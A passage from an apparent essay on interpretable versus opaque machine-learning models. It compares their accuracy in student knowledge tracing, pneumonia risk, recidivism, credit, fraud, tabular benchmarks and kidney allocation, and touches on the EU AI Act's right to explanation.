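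It is unclear whether anyone can use this right today. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX of the Act, while the postponement concerns Chapter III. Read literally, the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* therefore means that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying the systems in Annex III don't apply until December 2027.

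There is also no settled standard for a sufficient explanation. Ramachandram and colleagues note that few regulations define one. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Rudin had earlier worried that the EU's data protection law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate. A school might try to satisfy Article 86 by giving a student the predicted scores and the cut-off it applied, even if nobody there could say how the network produced those scores.

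## Accuracy comparisons in knowledge tracing

Rudin's case for interpretable models depends on their being about as accurate as opaque ones. In 2015 knowledge tracing seemed to be a clear counterexample, because DKT had a very large lead over BKT. Within a year, other researchers had traced most of that lead to faults in the data and in the comparison. In 2026 the remaining lead is a few hundredths of AUC on some data sets, and on others a simple model does as well or better.

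### The 2015 result

Piech and colleagues compared DKT with BKT on simulated students, eighth-grade mathematics data from Khan Academy, and the 2009–2010 ASSISTments records, which other researchers already used as a benchmark. They also tested a baseline that used no information about the individual student and predicted, for each exercise, the share of students who get it right.

| Data | Students | Answers | Rule that ignores the student | BKT | DKT |
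|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 4,000 | 200,000 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Khan Academy | 47,495 | 1,435,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| ASSISTments | 15,931 | 526,000 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The paper's headline result was a 25% gain in AUC on ASSISTments, from 0.69 for the best earlier model to 0.86 for DKT. Standard BKT scored 0.67. Because guessing already scores 0.5, the percentage if anything understates the gain. DKT scored 0.36 above guessing, while the best earlier model scored only 0.19 above it.

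BKT's score on the simulated students in the table looks odd because it is well below the score of the rule that ignores the student. BKT can imitate that rule if each exercise counts as a separate skill, so it should have come close to the rule's 0.64. When Khajah and colleagues ran it that way in 2016, it scored 0.62.

### Repeated answers

Suppose a question needs both fractions and decimals, and a student gets it wrong. The public ASSISTments file had one row for each skill, so this answer appeared as two rows, "fractions, wrong" followed by "decimals, wrong". DKT receives the first row before predicting the second, so it already has the answer it is supposed to predict. BKT doesn't get this help because it models each skill separately.

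According to *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), Xiong and colleagues found in 2016 that the repeated rows and a misunderstanding of the file's format had exaggerated DKT's lead. The corrected scores were about 0.75 for DKT, 0.73 for PFA and 0.63 for BKT. In *Back to the basics* (2016), Wilson, Karklin and colleagues found that about a quarter of all rows were repeats. Their own network matched the published 0.86 on the raw file but lost its advantage once they removed the repeats.

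A rough calculation suggests that a quarter is enough to explain the whole inflation. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.75 on ordinary rows and predicts every repeated row perfectly, with a 0 or a 1. If we pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random, the chance that neither is a repeat is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56, and the model ranks three quarters of those pairs correctly. It ranks all the other pairs correctly. The overall AUC is then 0.56 × 0.75 + 0.44 = 0.86. (A real network can't be certain which rows are repeats, so the exact match is partly luck.)

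The problem has persisted beyond the original file. *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (2025) warns that answers still leak into predictions when researchers split a question with several skills into separate rows. The remedy is to predict the student's success on each of the question's skills before the model receives the answer, then average the predictions.

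### What basic BKT was missing

Khajah and colleagues pointed to a different fault, in the AUC calculation. They suspected that Piech's group had pooled the predictions for all skills to compute a single AUC for DKT, but had computed an AUC for each skill and averaged them for BKT, a method that gives lower scores.

Suppose students get nine out of ten answers right on an easy skill and three out of ten on a hard one, and a model always predicts 0.9 for the easy skill and 0.3 for the hard one. Within each skill, every student gets the same prediction, so both AUCs are 0.5, and so is their average. But the pooled AUC is 0.81, because most of the right answers come from the easy skill and most of the wrong ones from the hard skill.

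The pooled calculation raised BKT's score on ASSISTments from 0.67 to 0.73, which closed 31.6% of the original 0.19 gap with DKT. Khajah and colleagues then listed the regularities that DKT could use and BKT could not, and gave BKT three extensions from earlier research, two of which they had helped develop.

The most effective extension of BKT on ASSISTments was forgetting. With the parameters from the earlier example (learn 0.1, guess 0.2, slip 0.1), if a student gets ten exercises right and then three wrong, basic BKT gives a probability above 0.999 that the student knows the skill. It predicts a 0.90 chance of success on the next exercise, because it treats all three errors as slips. If the model allows a 0.1 chance of forgetting after each exercise, the probability that the student knows the skill drops to 0.12 and the predicted chance of success to 0.29. The student can also forget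 after exercises on other skills, so one such exercise in between raises the chance of forgetting from 0.1 to 0.19.

Adding forgetting alone raised BKT's AUC to 0.83, which removed another 50.6% of the gap by the group's calculation (the rounded scores give 52.6%). But the new parameter doesn't necessarily measure forgetting. Khajah and colleagues added it to give recent answers more weight, and a few minutes of distraction would affect the data in the same way as forgetting. A teacher who took the parameter as a measure of memory could therefore be wrong, even though the model is interpretable.

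The second extension gives each student an overall ability. Higher ability raises the chance of guessing correctly and lowers the chance of slipping. For a new student, the model starts from the spread of abilities among earlier students and narrows it with each answer. Strong work on fractions can therefore raise the prediction for decimals, which cannot happen in basic BKT.

The third is skill discovery. A search procedure tries different groupings of the exercises and favours those in which students improve with practice as BKT predicts. It starts from any skill tags experts have supplied but can depart from them. Skill discovery matters most when there are no tags. In the simulated data, each student meets each exercise only once, so a model that treats every exercise as a separate skill cannot use a student's earlier answers to predict later ones. Grouping the exercises makes this possible.

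| Data | BKT with all three extensions | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering (statics) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Middle-school Spanish | 0.846 | 0.836 |

On average, the two models were equally accurate. Khajah and colleagues concluded that DKT succeeded because it could flexibly pick up simple regularities, not because it had learned a deep representation of knowledge.

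The DKT score in the ASSISTments row is from 2015 and uses the same split of the data, so the repeated answers probably raised it. BKT reached 0.90 when skill discovery used individual exercises instead of skill tags, but repeated answers may have raised that score too, because both copies of an answer carry the same exercise label and would end up in the same skill. In later tests by Gervet and colleagues, the two models were still about tied on this benchmark, with much lower scores of 0.759 for extended BKT and 0.757 for DKT.

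### Item response theory with a moving ability

Wilson and colleagues, most of whom worked at the adaptive-learning company Knewton, compared DKT with IRT models, which include the ability estimate that critics say DKT lacks. They estimated each question's difficulty from one group of students. Then, for each new student, they re-estimated ability before every prediction, using all the answers so far. This largely answers the objection that IRT assumes a fixed ability, since the estimate changes as the student works.

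They also tried two extensions of IRT. In hierarchical IRT, questions made from the same template, such as "What is x + y?", have difficulties that cluster around a shared average. If few students have answered a question, the model can still estimate a sensible difficulty from other questions with the same template. In temporal IRT, a student's ability drifts from one answer to the next, so older answers count for less.

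The IRT models matched or beat DKT on all three data sets: ASSISTments without the repeats, 3.7 million answers from an algebra tutor, and about a million answers from Knewton's own platform. The hierarchical version had the best AUC on each. The temporal version helped only on the Knewton data, where recent answers were noticeably more informative than old ones.

IRT had more detailed information than DKT in the two larger data sets, because DKT needed too much computation to handle individual questions and used broader labels instead. In the algebra data, IRT could use the difficulty of each of 207,856 problem steps, while DKT had 494 skills. The result is therefore better evidence of what a company could usefully run in 2016 than of which model learns more from the same information.

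### Data size and timing

By then three groups had each compared DKT with a different rival, mostly on different data. In 2020 Gervet and colleagues put the main types of model through the same tests on nine data sets. Their strongest simple model was a logistic regression that combined IRT with PFA and added two counts, the student's total right and wrong answers on all skills so far:

z = ability − difficulty + a·log(1 + all right answers) + b·log(1 + all wrong answers) + the PFA terms for each skill

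As in PFA, the S-shaped curve turns z into a probability. The logarithms make the tenth right answer matter less than the first. Because the researchers tested on new students without fitting an ability for them, the ability term contributed nothing to the model's test results. The two total counts substituted for it, and adding them improved the predictions on every data set.

| Data | Logistic regression | DKT |
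|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Algebra 2005–06 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006–07 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| Squirrel AI (a Chinese tutoring company) | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Statics | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| ASSISTments 2012–13 | 0.751 | 0.771 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.702 | 0.731 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.714 | 0.770 |

Gervet and colleagues attribute the split partly to the amount of data, which they measured by the number of students per question. When they trained both models on subsets of the Squirrel AI data, logistic regression predicted better up to about a million answers, and DKT predicted better after that. DKT has many more weights, so it overfits when there is little data.

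DKT also keeps the order of the answers, which counts discard. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers trained a separate network for each skill, so DKT couldn't use answers on other skills. It still beat logistic regression on statics (0.827 against 0.819) and on ASSISTments 2017 (0.744 against 0.714), where students mostly work through the material in a set order. The 2017 data also include repeated attempts at the same question. With first attempts only, DKT's lead there fell from 0.056 to 0.016.

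DKT did worst where students had answered thousands of questions. On the Spanish data, it stopped improving after about 1,000 answers from a student, while logistic regression kept getting better. With new students on Squirrel AI, however, DKT came close to its best performance after 10 answers, while logistic regression needed 60. Accuracy on the first few answers might reasonably matter more for a platform that students use for only a few weeks. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis of the 2009 ASSISTments data, which similarly suggests that deep models' overall lead over BKT and PFA may come partly from their better first predictions.

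The ranking also depends on the network's setup. DKT usually did best when its input named the skill and its output gave a prediction for each question, although its creators had presented it as not needing expert skill tags. On Squirrel AI, that version scored 0.772. The usual version, which uses skills for both input and output, scored 0.704 and would have ranked clearly below logistic regression.

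### Replication problems

In *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*, Sarsa, Leinonen and Hellas (2022) rebuilt several deep models from their published descriptions and trained 5,880 versions on seven data sets. The deep models beat Gervet's logistic regression on three of the five real data sets and on both simulated ones. Logistic regression did better on a new set of programming exercises, with an AUC of 0.843 against 0.827 for the best networks.

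On the 2009 ASSISTments data, their results reverse Gervet's ranking. They got 0.814 for DKT and 0.729 for logistic regression, while Gervet and colleagues got 0.757 and 0.772. The two groups used different versions of the data. Theirs had 325,515 answers and Gervet's had 278,868. Saputra (2026), in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, counted 283,105 answers with a skill tag in the corrected official file. If the extra rows in the larger version are questions listed once per skill, the old leak may explain much of DKT's 0.814. Saputra also compared the official file with a copy that circulates online and found that 817 of the 4,148 students in both had different answer sequences.

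Later studies did not reproduce some published scores. SAKT, a 2019 model, uses attention, which weights each past answer by its relevance to the next question instead of keeping a running summary. Its creators reported an AUC of 0.85 on ASSISTments 2015, but Gervet and colleagues got 0.73, and Sarsa and colleagues got 0.714. Sarsa and colleagues also found that the published code for another model, DKVMN, did not match its published description, so they had to test both.

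Changing the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, changed the AUC by at most 0.001 for well-tuned models and by up to 0.018 for badly tuned versions of SAKT. Data handling had larger effects. For example, discarding everything after a student's first 200 attempts lowered DKT's AUC on ASSISTments 2017 by 0.027, as much as many reported differences between models.

The choice of measure can also make a model look better than it is. On ASSISTments 2015, a rule that always predicts that the student will answer correctly was 73.8% accurate, while the best network was 75.1% accurate. The same rule beat every deep model on F1, which combines precision and recall for correct answers.

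Results from larger data sets have not settled which model is more accurate. Sarsa and colleagues describe two studies of EdNet, which has records from about 600,000 students. In one, DKT scored 0.76 on a sample of 50,000 students, just behind logistic regression at 0.77, but only 0.72 on the full data. This contradicts the pattern Gervet's group found, in which more data favours DKT. In the other study, DKT scored about 0.74.

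### Standings in 2026

Most new knowledge tracing models use attention. Jiang and colleagues tested a wide range of deep models in October 2026, and the original deep knowledge tracing model (DKT) performed better than its age would suggest.

| Data | DKT | Best attention model |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS Task 3/4 (multiple-choice mathematics) | 0.766 | 0.801 |
| Algebra 2005 | 0.809 | 0.828 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.727 | 0.726 |

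(The table leaves out ATKT, a recurrent model that scored 0.807 on ASSISTments 2015. A variant named ATKTFix scored only 0.721, so the higher figure is probably an artefact.)

The gains are uneven. Jiang and colleagues used a simple statistical predictor to sort the NIPS answers by uncertainty, then added a neural network to it. The network raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on answers whose predicted chance of being right was close to 0 or 1, and by 8.9 points on answers where that chance was roughly between 0.24 and 0.76. The second group is the one that matters when a tutor looks for an exercise within a student's reach.

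Their comparison of deep models leaves out BKT, IRT, PFA and logistic regression, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a school would lose by using an interpretable model. On the algebra data, the best attention model beat DKT by 0.019, and logistic regression had beaten DKT by 0.010 in Gervet's tests. If those differences carry over even though the data were prepared differently, a rough guess is that attention leads logistic regression by about 0.01.

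In November 2026, Saputra directly compared a GRU, a recurrent network similar to DKT, with a version of PFA that also counts answers on other skills. On the corrected 2009 ASSISTments data, the GRU had an AUC of 0.732 and this version of PFA had 0.695. Given 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the GRU would therefore rank the right answer higher in about four more pairs. In 2015, the reported difference between DKT and BKT on this benchmark was 19 pairs per 100.

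Even that difference may arise because the models receive different information. In a second experiment, on 4,000 students from the 2015 data, Saputra gave every model the same 20 previous answers and compared the models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the result (lower is better).

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on counts | 0.1767 |
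| Recurrent network | 0.1751 |
| Logistic regression that also uses the order of answers | 0.1739 |

The network beat the model that only counted answers, but lost by 0.00125 to the one that also had their order. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.00008 to 0.00243, so the result is barely distinguishable from a tie. The experiment covers one platform, and a network with longer histories and more students to train on might do better. Still, the result fits what Khajah's group would have predicted, that a simpler model can use the same information as the network once someone identifies it.

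Large language models have so far done poorly at this task on their own. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested four open models without training them on student data, and their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.56. In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), DKT beat the small model Llama 3-8B even after Llama was trained on ASSISTments records. Llama's mastery estimates also jumped about from one answer to the next. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that specialised models were more accurate than language models, and orders of magnitude cheaper and faster.

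These tests used models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so they don't show how well a language model could do. Combining a language model with a sequence model looks more promising. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) reports that Wang and colleagues achieved state-of-the-art results this way, though it describes such methods as generally opaque.

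### AUC and decisions about students

A good part of the AUC in these comparisons comes from differences in difficulty between skills, not from anything about the student. In Saputra's tests on the online copy of the 2009 data, a rule that predicts each skill's average success rate scored 0.623, and the recurrent network scored 0.747. A rule that only separates easy skills from hard ones therefore achieves about half of the network's margin over guessing. That half doesn't help a tutor decide whether a particular student can stop practising fractions.

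Saputra also ran two versions of BKT on that data, one with parameters fixed in advance and one with parameters tuned on other students. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.675 and 0.672, but the first version's predictions differed from actual success rates by about 12 percentage points on average, and the second's by about 3. Choosing by AUC would have meant picking the first version, and a tutor that used it to stop practice at a fixed predicted score would have stopped at the wrong times.

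Gervet and colleagues also checked whether predicted success rates matched actual ones. On the 2009 ASSISTments data, both DKT and logistic regression overpredicted success on questions that few students got right and underpredicted it on questions that most got right. Some of this could be chance, since half the questions in that data had answers from ten or fewer students, and a question can look hard because the few students who answered it happened to be weak. On the much larger Squirrel AI data, both models' predictions were close to the actual rates.

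Models with similar accuracy can also lead to very different decisions, as Gervet and colleagues note, citing Rollinson and Brunskill (2015). For example, two BKT models might differ only in the guess probability, which is 0.2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. After three right answers in a row, they predict success on the next exercise with similar probabilities, 0.89 and 0.82. But the first gives a probability of 0.98 that the student knows the skill, and the second gives 0.81. With the usual threshold of 0.95, a tutor using the first model would move the student on, while a tutor using the second would keep assigning exercises.

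The log doesn't show which of them is right, because a tutor that stops fraction practice once it judges that a student has mastered fractions records no more of that student's fraction answers. To find out whether the student had learned the skill, someone would have to ask them more fraction questions later or give them a test outside the tutor.

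## Accuracy comparisons in medicine, justice and credit

Hospital records have the same kind of gap as a tutor's log. They show how patients fared with the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared without it. Because of this gap, researchers in the 1990s rejected their most accurate model for predicting pneumonia deaths, a neural network, and chose a less accurate one that they could read and correct. In later comparisons on medical, criminal and financial records, the best interpretable models have mostly matched the opaque ones or trailed them by a few percentage points.

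### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from two decades earlier, in which researchers wanted to predict each patient's chance of dying so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. On one set of patients, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, it led by about 0.02.

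The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules. The rules predicted less accurately than the network, but people could read them. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern in the records was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

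Suppose 5% of asthmatics die when they get intensive care, 20% would die at home, and the average for all patients is 11%. (The death rates for asthmatics are invented.) A model trained on the records will predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatics. If a hospital then sends them home because of that prediction, their risk rises to 20%, and the prediction is no longer accurate as it was for past patients.

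Testing the model on more patients would not have revealed the problem. The test patients received the same care, so the asthma pattern holds for them too, and using it improves a model's AUC.

The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern as well. They could have fixed that, for example by deleting the asthma variable and retraining. But they couldn't tell what else the network had learned, and that worried them. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, the network might have treated pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

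The researchers never found the asthma pattern in the network, but inferred that it was there because the rule learner had found it. Later accounts sometimes get this wrong. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe the case as a demonstration that a black-box model had learned the pattern.

The network's advantage was also less clear than the story suggests. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, using 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. They used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those patients had died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other when each model selected 10% of the patients, and also when each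 selected 60%.

When each model selected about 30% of the patients, or roughly 1,300 people, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. That is at most about 20 deaths per model, too few to rank the models reliably. Cooper and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between logistic regression and any of the other seven models.

### What a generalized additive model displays

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, or GAM. It adds up a separate contribution from each variable:

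log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each f is a curve fitted to the data. If all the curves are straight lines, the result is ordinary logistic regression. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that this family of models also includes scoring systems, which add up points. Performance factors analysis also belongs to it and uses a straight line for each count of successes and failures.

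A doctor sees the model as a series of graphs, one per variable, with the variable along the bottom and the added risk up the side. In the pneumonia model, the graph for age is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from 66 to 90 and then levels off. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% chance of death. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever whose other variables add nothing, the total is about −0.85, or a 30% chance of death.

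The model also includes ten pairs of variables that jointly affect risk, each shown as a heat map. One heat map shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients.

Caruana and colleagues compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset, where the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained on 195,901 patients from the larger dataset and tested on 100,823.

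| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees, which makes them hard to interpret. Neither was meaningfully more accurate than the GAM with pairs. The table does not include a neural network, but a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the GAM was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

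Logistic regression may have done worse on the pneumonia data largely because doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges by hand. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GAM with pairs the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The GAM had learned the asthma pattern too, but a graph made it visible, and a doctor could set asthma's contribution to the prediction to zero or redraw it. In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s project had missed both patterns.

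A graph doesn't show which patterns are mistakes, though. Risk jumps at about age 67, perhaps because people's activity and health insurance change when they retire, or perhaps by chance. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that equally accurate GAMs can learn contradictory patterns from the same data, and that GAMs restricted to a few variables can be unfair to rare groups of patients.

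### Reoffending, credit and fraud

The best-known comparisons in criminal justice use records that ProPublica collected on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. About 45% of them reoffended within two years, so always predicting no new offence is right about 55% of the time. Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with their own models in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*.

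| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression on age and number of prior convictions | 66.8% |
| Nonlinear model (support vector machine) on seven variables | 65.2% |

Rudin's group used a list of three rules to predict new arrests. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

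These results are good evidence against paying for a secret formula, but weaker evidence about complex models, since COMPAS itself may be quite simple. The researchers also fitted their models to these Broward County records, while the makers of COMPAS did not. The nonlinear model is a fairer test, and it did no better than two variables, which suggests that the records don't contain much more information about who will reoffend.

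In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released 10,459 applications for home-equity credit lines and invited researchers to build explainable models from them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, sorted the 23 variables into themes, gave each theme a small risk score and combined the scores. They reported that the resulting model was as accurate as neural networks. Rudin was on the team, so this is not independent support for Rudin's argument.

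Detecting card fraud is a different problem from deciding whom to lend to. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, give scores for the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern GAM built from small decision trees. On card fraud, its AUC was 0.981, the same as for XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. Logistic regression scored 0.979. In their own run, the EBM caught 97 of 123 frauds among about 71,000 transactions and raised 10 false alarms.

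On a small heart-disease data set, the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost scored 0.851. But these scores come from the documentation of the software package that includes the EBM. When Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the EBM themselves, it scored 0.887.

### Benchmarks across many data sets

Researchers have also tested models on many tabular datasets to estimate how much less accurate interpretable models typically are. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by Hand that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

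Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a similar measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is the error of a naive rule, and researchers usually estimate the best achievable error with a flexible opaque model. If the naive rule is wrong 40% of the time, the opaque model 20% and the readable model 22%, the readable model achieves 18 points of the opaque model's 20-point improvement, so its completeness is 90%. Liang reports that economists' models came close to 100% completeness in several studies of human behaviour, including choices between gambles and cooperation in repeated games.

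Opaque models have since improved. The newest kind, the tabular foundation model, is a neural network trained in advance, often on artificial tables. It makes predictions for a new table without further training, using that table's labelled rows as examples. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared one of these models, TabICLv2, with older models on four collections of classification tasks. The table shows average accuracy.

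| Collection (number of data sets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost (boosted trees) | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The EBM is nearly as accurate as boosted trees, the standard opaque choice for tables, but 1.4 to 5.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2. In a screening programme for 100,000 people, a three-point gap means 3,000 more wrong predictions. On 119 tasks of predicting a quantity instead of a category, the EBM's typical error was about 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

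Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per data set, so the gaps could differ for a hospital with 100,000 records. Their method fits a small linear model to each case and came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2. However, it relies on TabICLv2 to choose similar cases and supply the targets for the fit, and the linear model doesn't explain those steps.

TabICLv2 was no longer the strongest of these models by the end of October 2026. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rated its new model 115 Elo points above TabICLv2 on the TabArena benchmark, and ten other entries ranked higher still. By the usual Elo formula, a 115-point lead means winning about two comparisons in three. Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much, so these rankings don't show how many more patients a hospital would classify correctly.

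Other recent work is more favourable to interpretable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite a study of GAMs by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off. They also tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that none was consistently best at classification. Their "interpretability tax" is longer training time, which matters much less to a patient than a wrong prediction.

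The loss in accuracy also depends heavily on which interpretable model one tries. In *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost had an average F1 score of 0.974 on one data set. Logistic regression scored only 0.358, but a single decision tree reached 0.932. Someone who tried only logistic regression would have concluded that interpretable models were far less accurate on that data.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes a particular weakness of GAMs to interactions between variables. For example, a treatment might be dangerous only for elderly patients who have kidney disease and take a certain drug. A GAM with pairwise interactions cannot fully represent an effect that depends on all three conditions, but a decision tree can do so with three questions.

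### Kidney allocation

A study of US kidney donations shows where these drawbacks arise within a single task. When someone donates a kidney after death, the transplant system offers it to patients in a fixed order of priority. The kidney deteriorates while patients turn it down, and in 2023 nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors went unused. The organisation placing the kidney can offer it out of sequence to save time, but this is unfair to the patients it skips.

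Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to flag kidneys that need this faster route. It estimates the probability p that one of the first 100 patients in line will accept the kidney. They set a penalty of 1 for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and 0.5 for needlessly taking an easy one out. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for keeping a kidney in the queue and 0.5p for taking it out. These are equal when p is 2/3, so the kidney should stay in the queue if p is higher and leave it if p is lower.

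Two readable models, a decision tree and a list of 80 rules extracted from a random forest, estimate p. Each final group in the tree and each rule has a 99% confidence interval for p, based on kidneys kept out of training. A model "certifies" a decision only if the whole interval is on one side of 2/3. When several rules apply to the same kidney, the interval runs from their lowest bound to their highest, so all of those rules have to support the decision.

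For one group of kidneys, the tree's interval is 0.499 to 0.663, entirely below 2/3, so the tree certifies the faster route. No rule on the list covers these kidneys, so the second model abstains and the system uses the tree's decision. For another group, the tree's interval is 0.486 to 0.710, which includes 2/3, and again no rule applies. Neither model certifies a decision, so the system defers. It also defers when the two models certify opposite decisions.

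In the experiment, XGBoost was used to decide on the deferred kidneys, which a person would review in practice. Pollack and colleagues trained the models on 100,674 kidneys and tested them on 21,574.

| Test kidneys | Number | Accuracy, XGBoost | Accuracy, rules | Average cost, XGBoost | Average cost, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models certify the same decision | 17,121 | 85.3% | 84.9% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
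| Only the tree certifies | 1,689 | 65.8% | 56.5% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
| Only the rule list certifies | 1,371 | 65.3% | 60.6% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Deferred | 1,393 | 70.4% | – | 0.202 | – |
| All (rules plus XGBoost for deferred cases) | 21,574 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 0.131 | 0.143 |

The two readable models were almost as accurate as XGBoost on the kidneys where they agreed, about four fifths of the total. Overall, the system's average cost was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's. About two-thirds of that difference came from the 14% of kidneys that only one model certified.

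A hospital system could therefore defer those kidneys as well. By the figures in the table, this would reduce the extra cost to 3 or 4%, and readable rules would still decide 79% of cases. But if people rather than XGBoost handled the deferred cases, they would have to review 4,453 kidneys instead of 1,393.

Always keeping a kidney in the queue would be right 65.5% of the time. The system achieves about 92% of XGBoost's improvement over that rule, which is a good result by Liang's measure. The remaining gap still matters to patients. Among 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone to waste, XGBoost flagged 2,079 for the faster route and the system flagged 1,920, a difference of 159. Nobody knows how many of those 159 would have been transplanted.

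All these scores measure agreement with past decisions by doctors and patients, some of which may have been mistaken. The readable rules can be checked for such mistakes, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare the 113 rules behind the certified decisions with medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite decision for eight.

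Six of those eight concern donors with acute kidney injury. The rules send these kidneys out of sequence because patients and doctors have tended to refuse them, but recent studies suggest that injured kidneys do not necessarily fail sooner after transplant. As with asthma, the models had learned a real pattern in past practice that may be a poor guide to future decisions. Doctors still need to check the agent's advice, but reviewing 113 rules is far more practical than reviewing 21,574 kidneys.

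### Tables and images

All the comparisons so far use tables whose columns mostly mean something to a specialist. Sometimes people did a lot of work to produce those columns. For example, the pneumonia data included chest X-ray findings, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs, because someone had already read the images and recorded them.

A GAM can learn how much risk a collapsed lung adds, but it can't do much with the brightness of the pixel at a fixed position, which may show lung in one patient and rib in the next. Neural networks are useful for images because they can combine pixels into features such as edges, shapes and textures without anyone specifying them. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) follows Rudin in arguing that the trade-off need not arise with tables, unlike with images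 or text.

A neural network can learn the wrong features. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which a network for detecting pneumonia relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-rays instead of signs of disease. If the data were in a table, the hospital would be a column that anyone could see and delete.

Research on breast-cancer screening has directly measured how much accuracy an image model loses when it is simplified. Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly et al., 2024) kept the part of Mirai that extracts features from the images but replaced the rest with a simple comparison of the left and right breasts. Larger differences between matching areas raise the predicted risk, and a radiologist can see which area produced the score.

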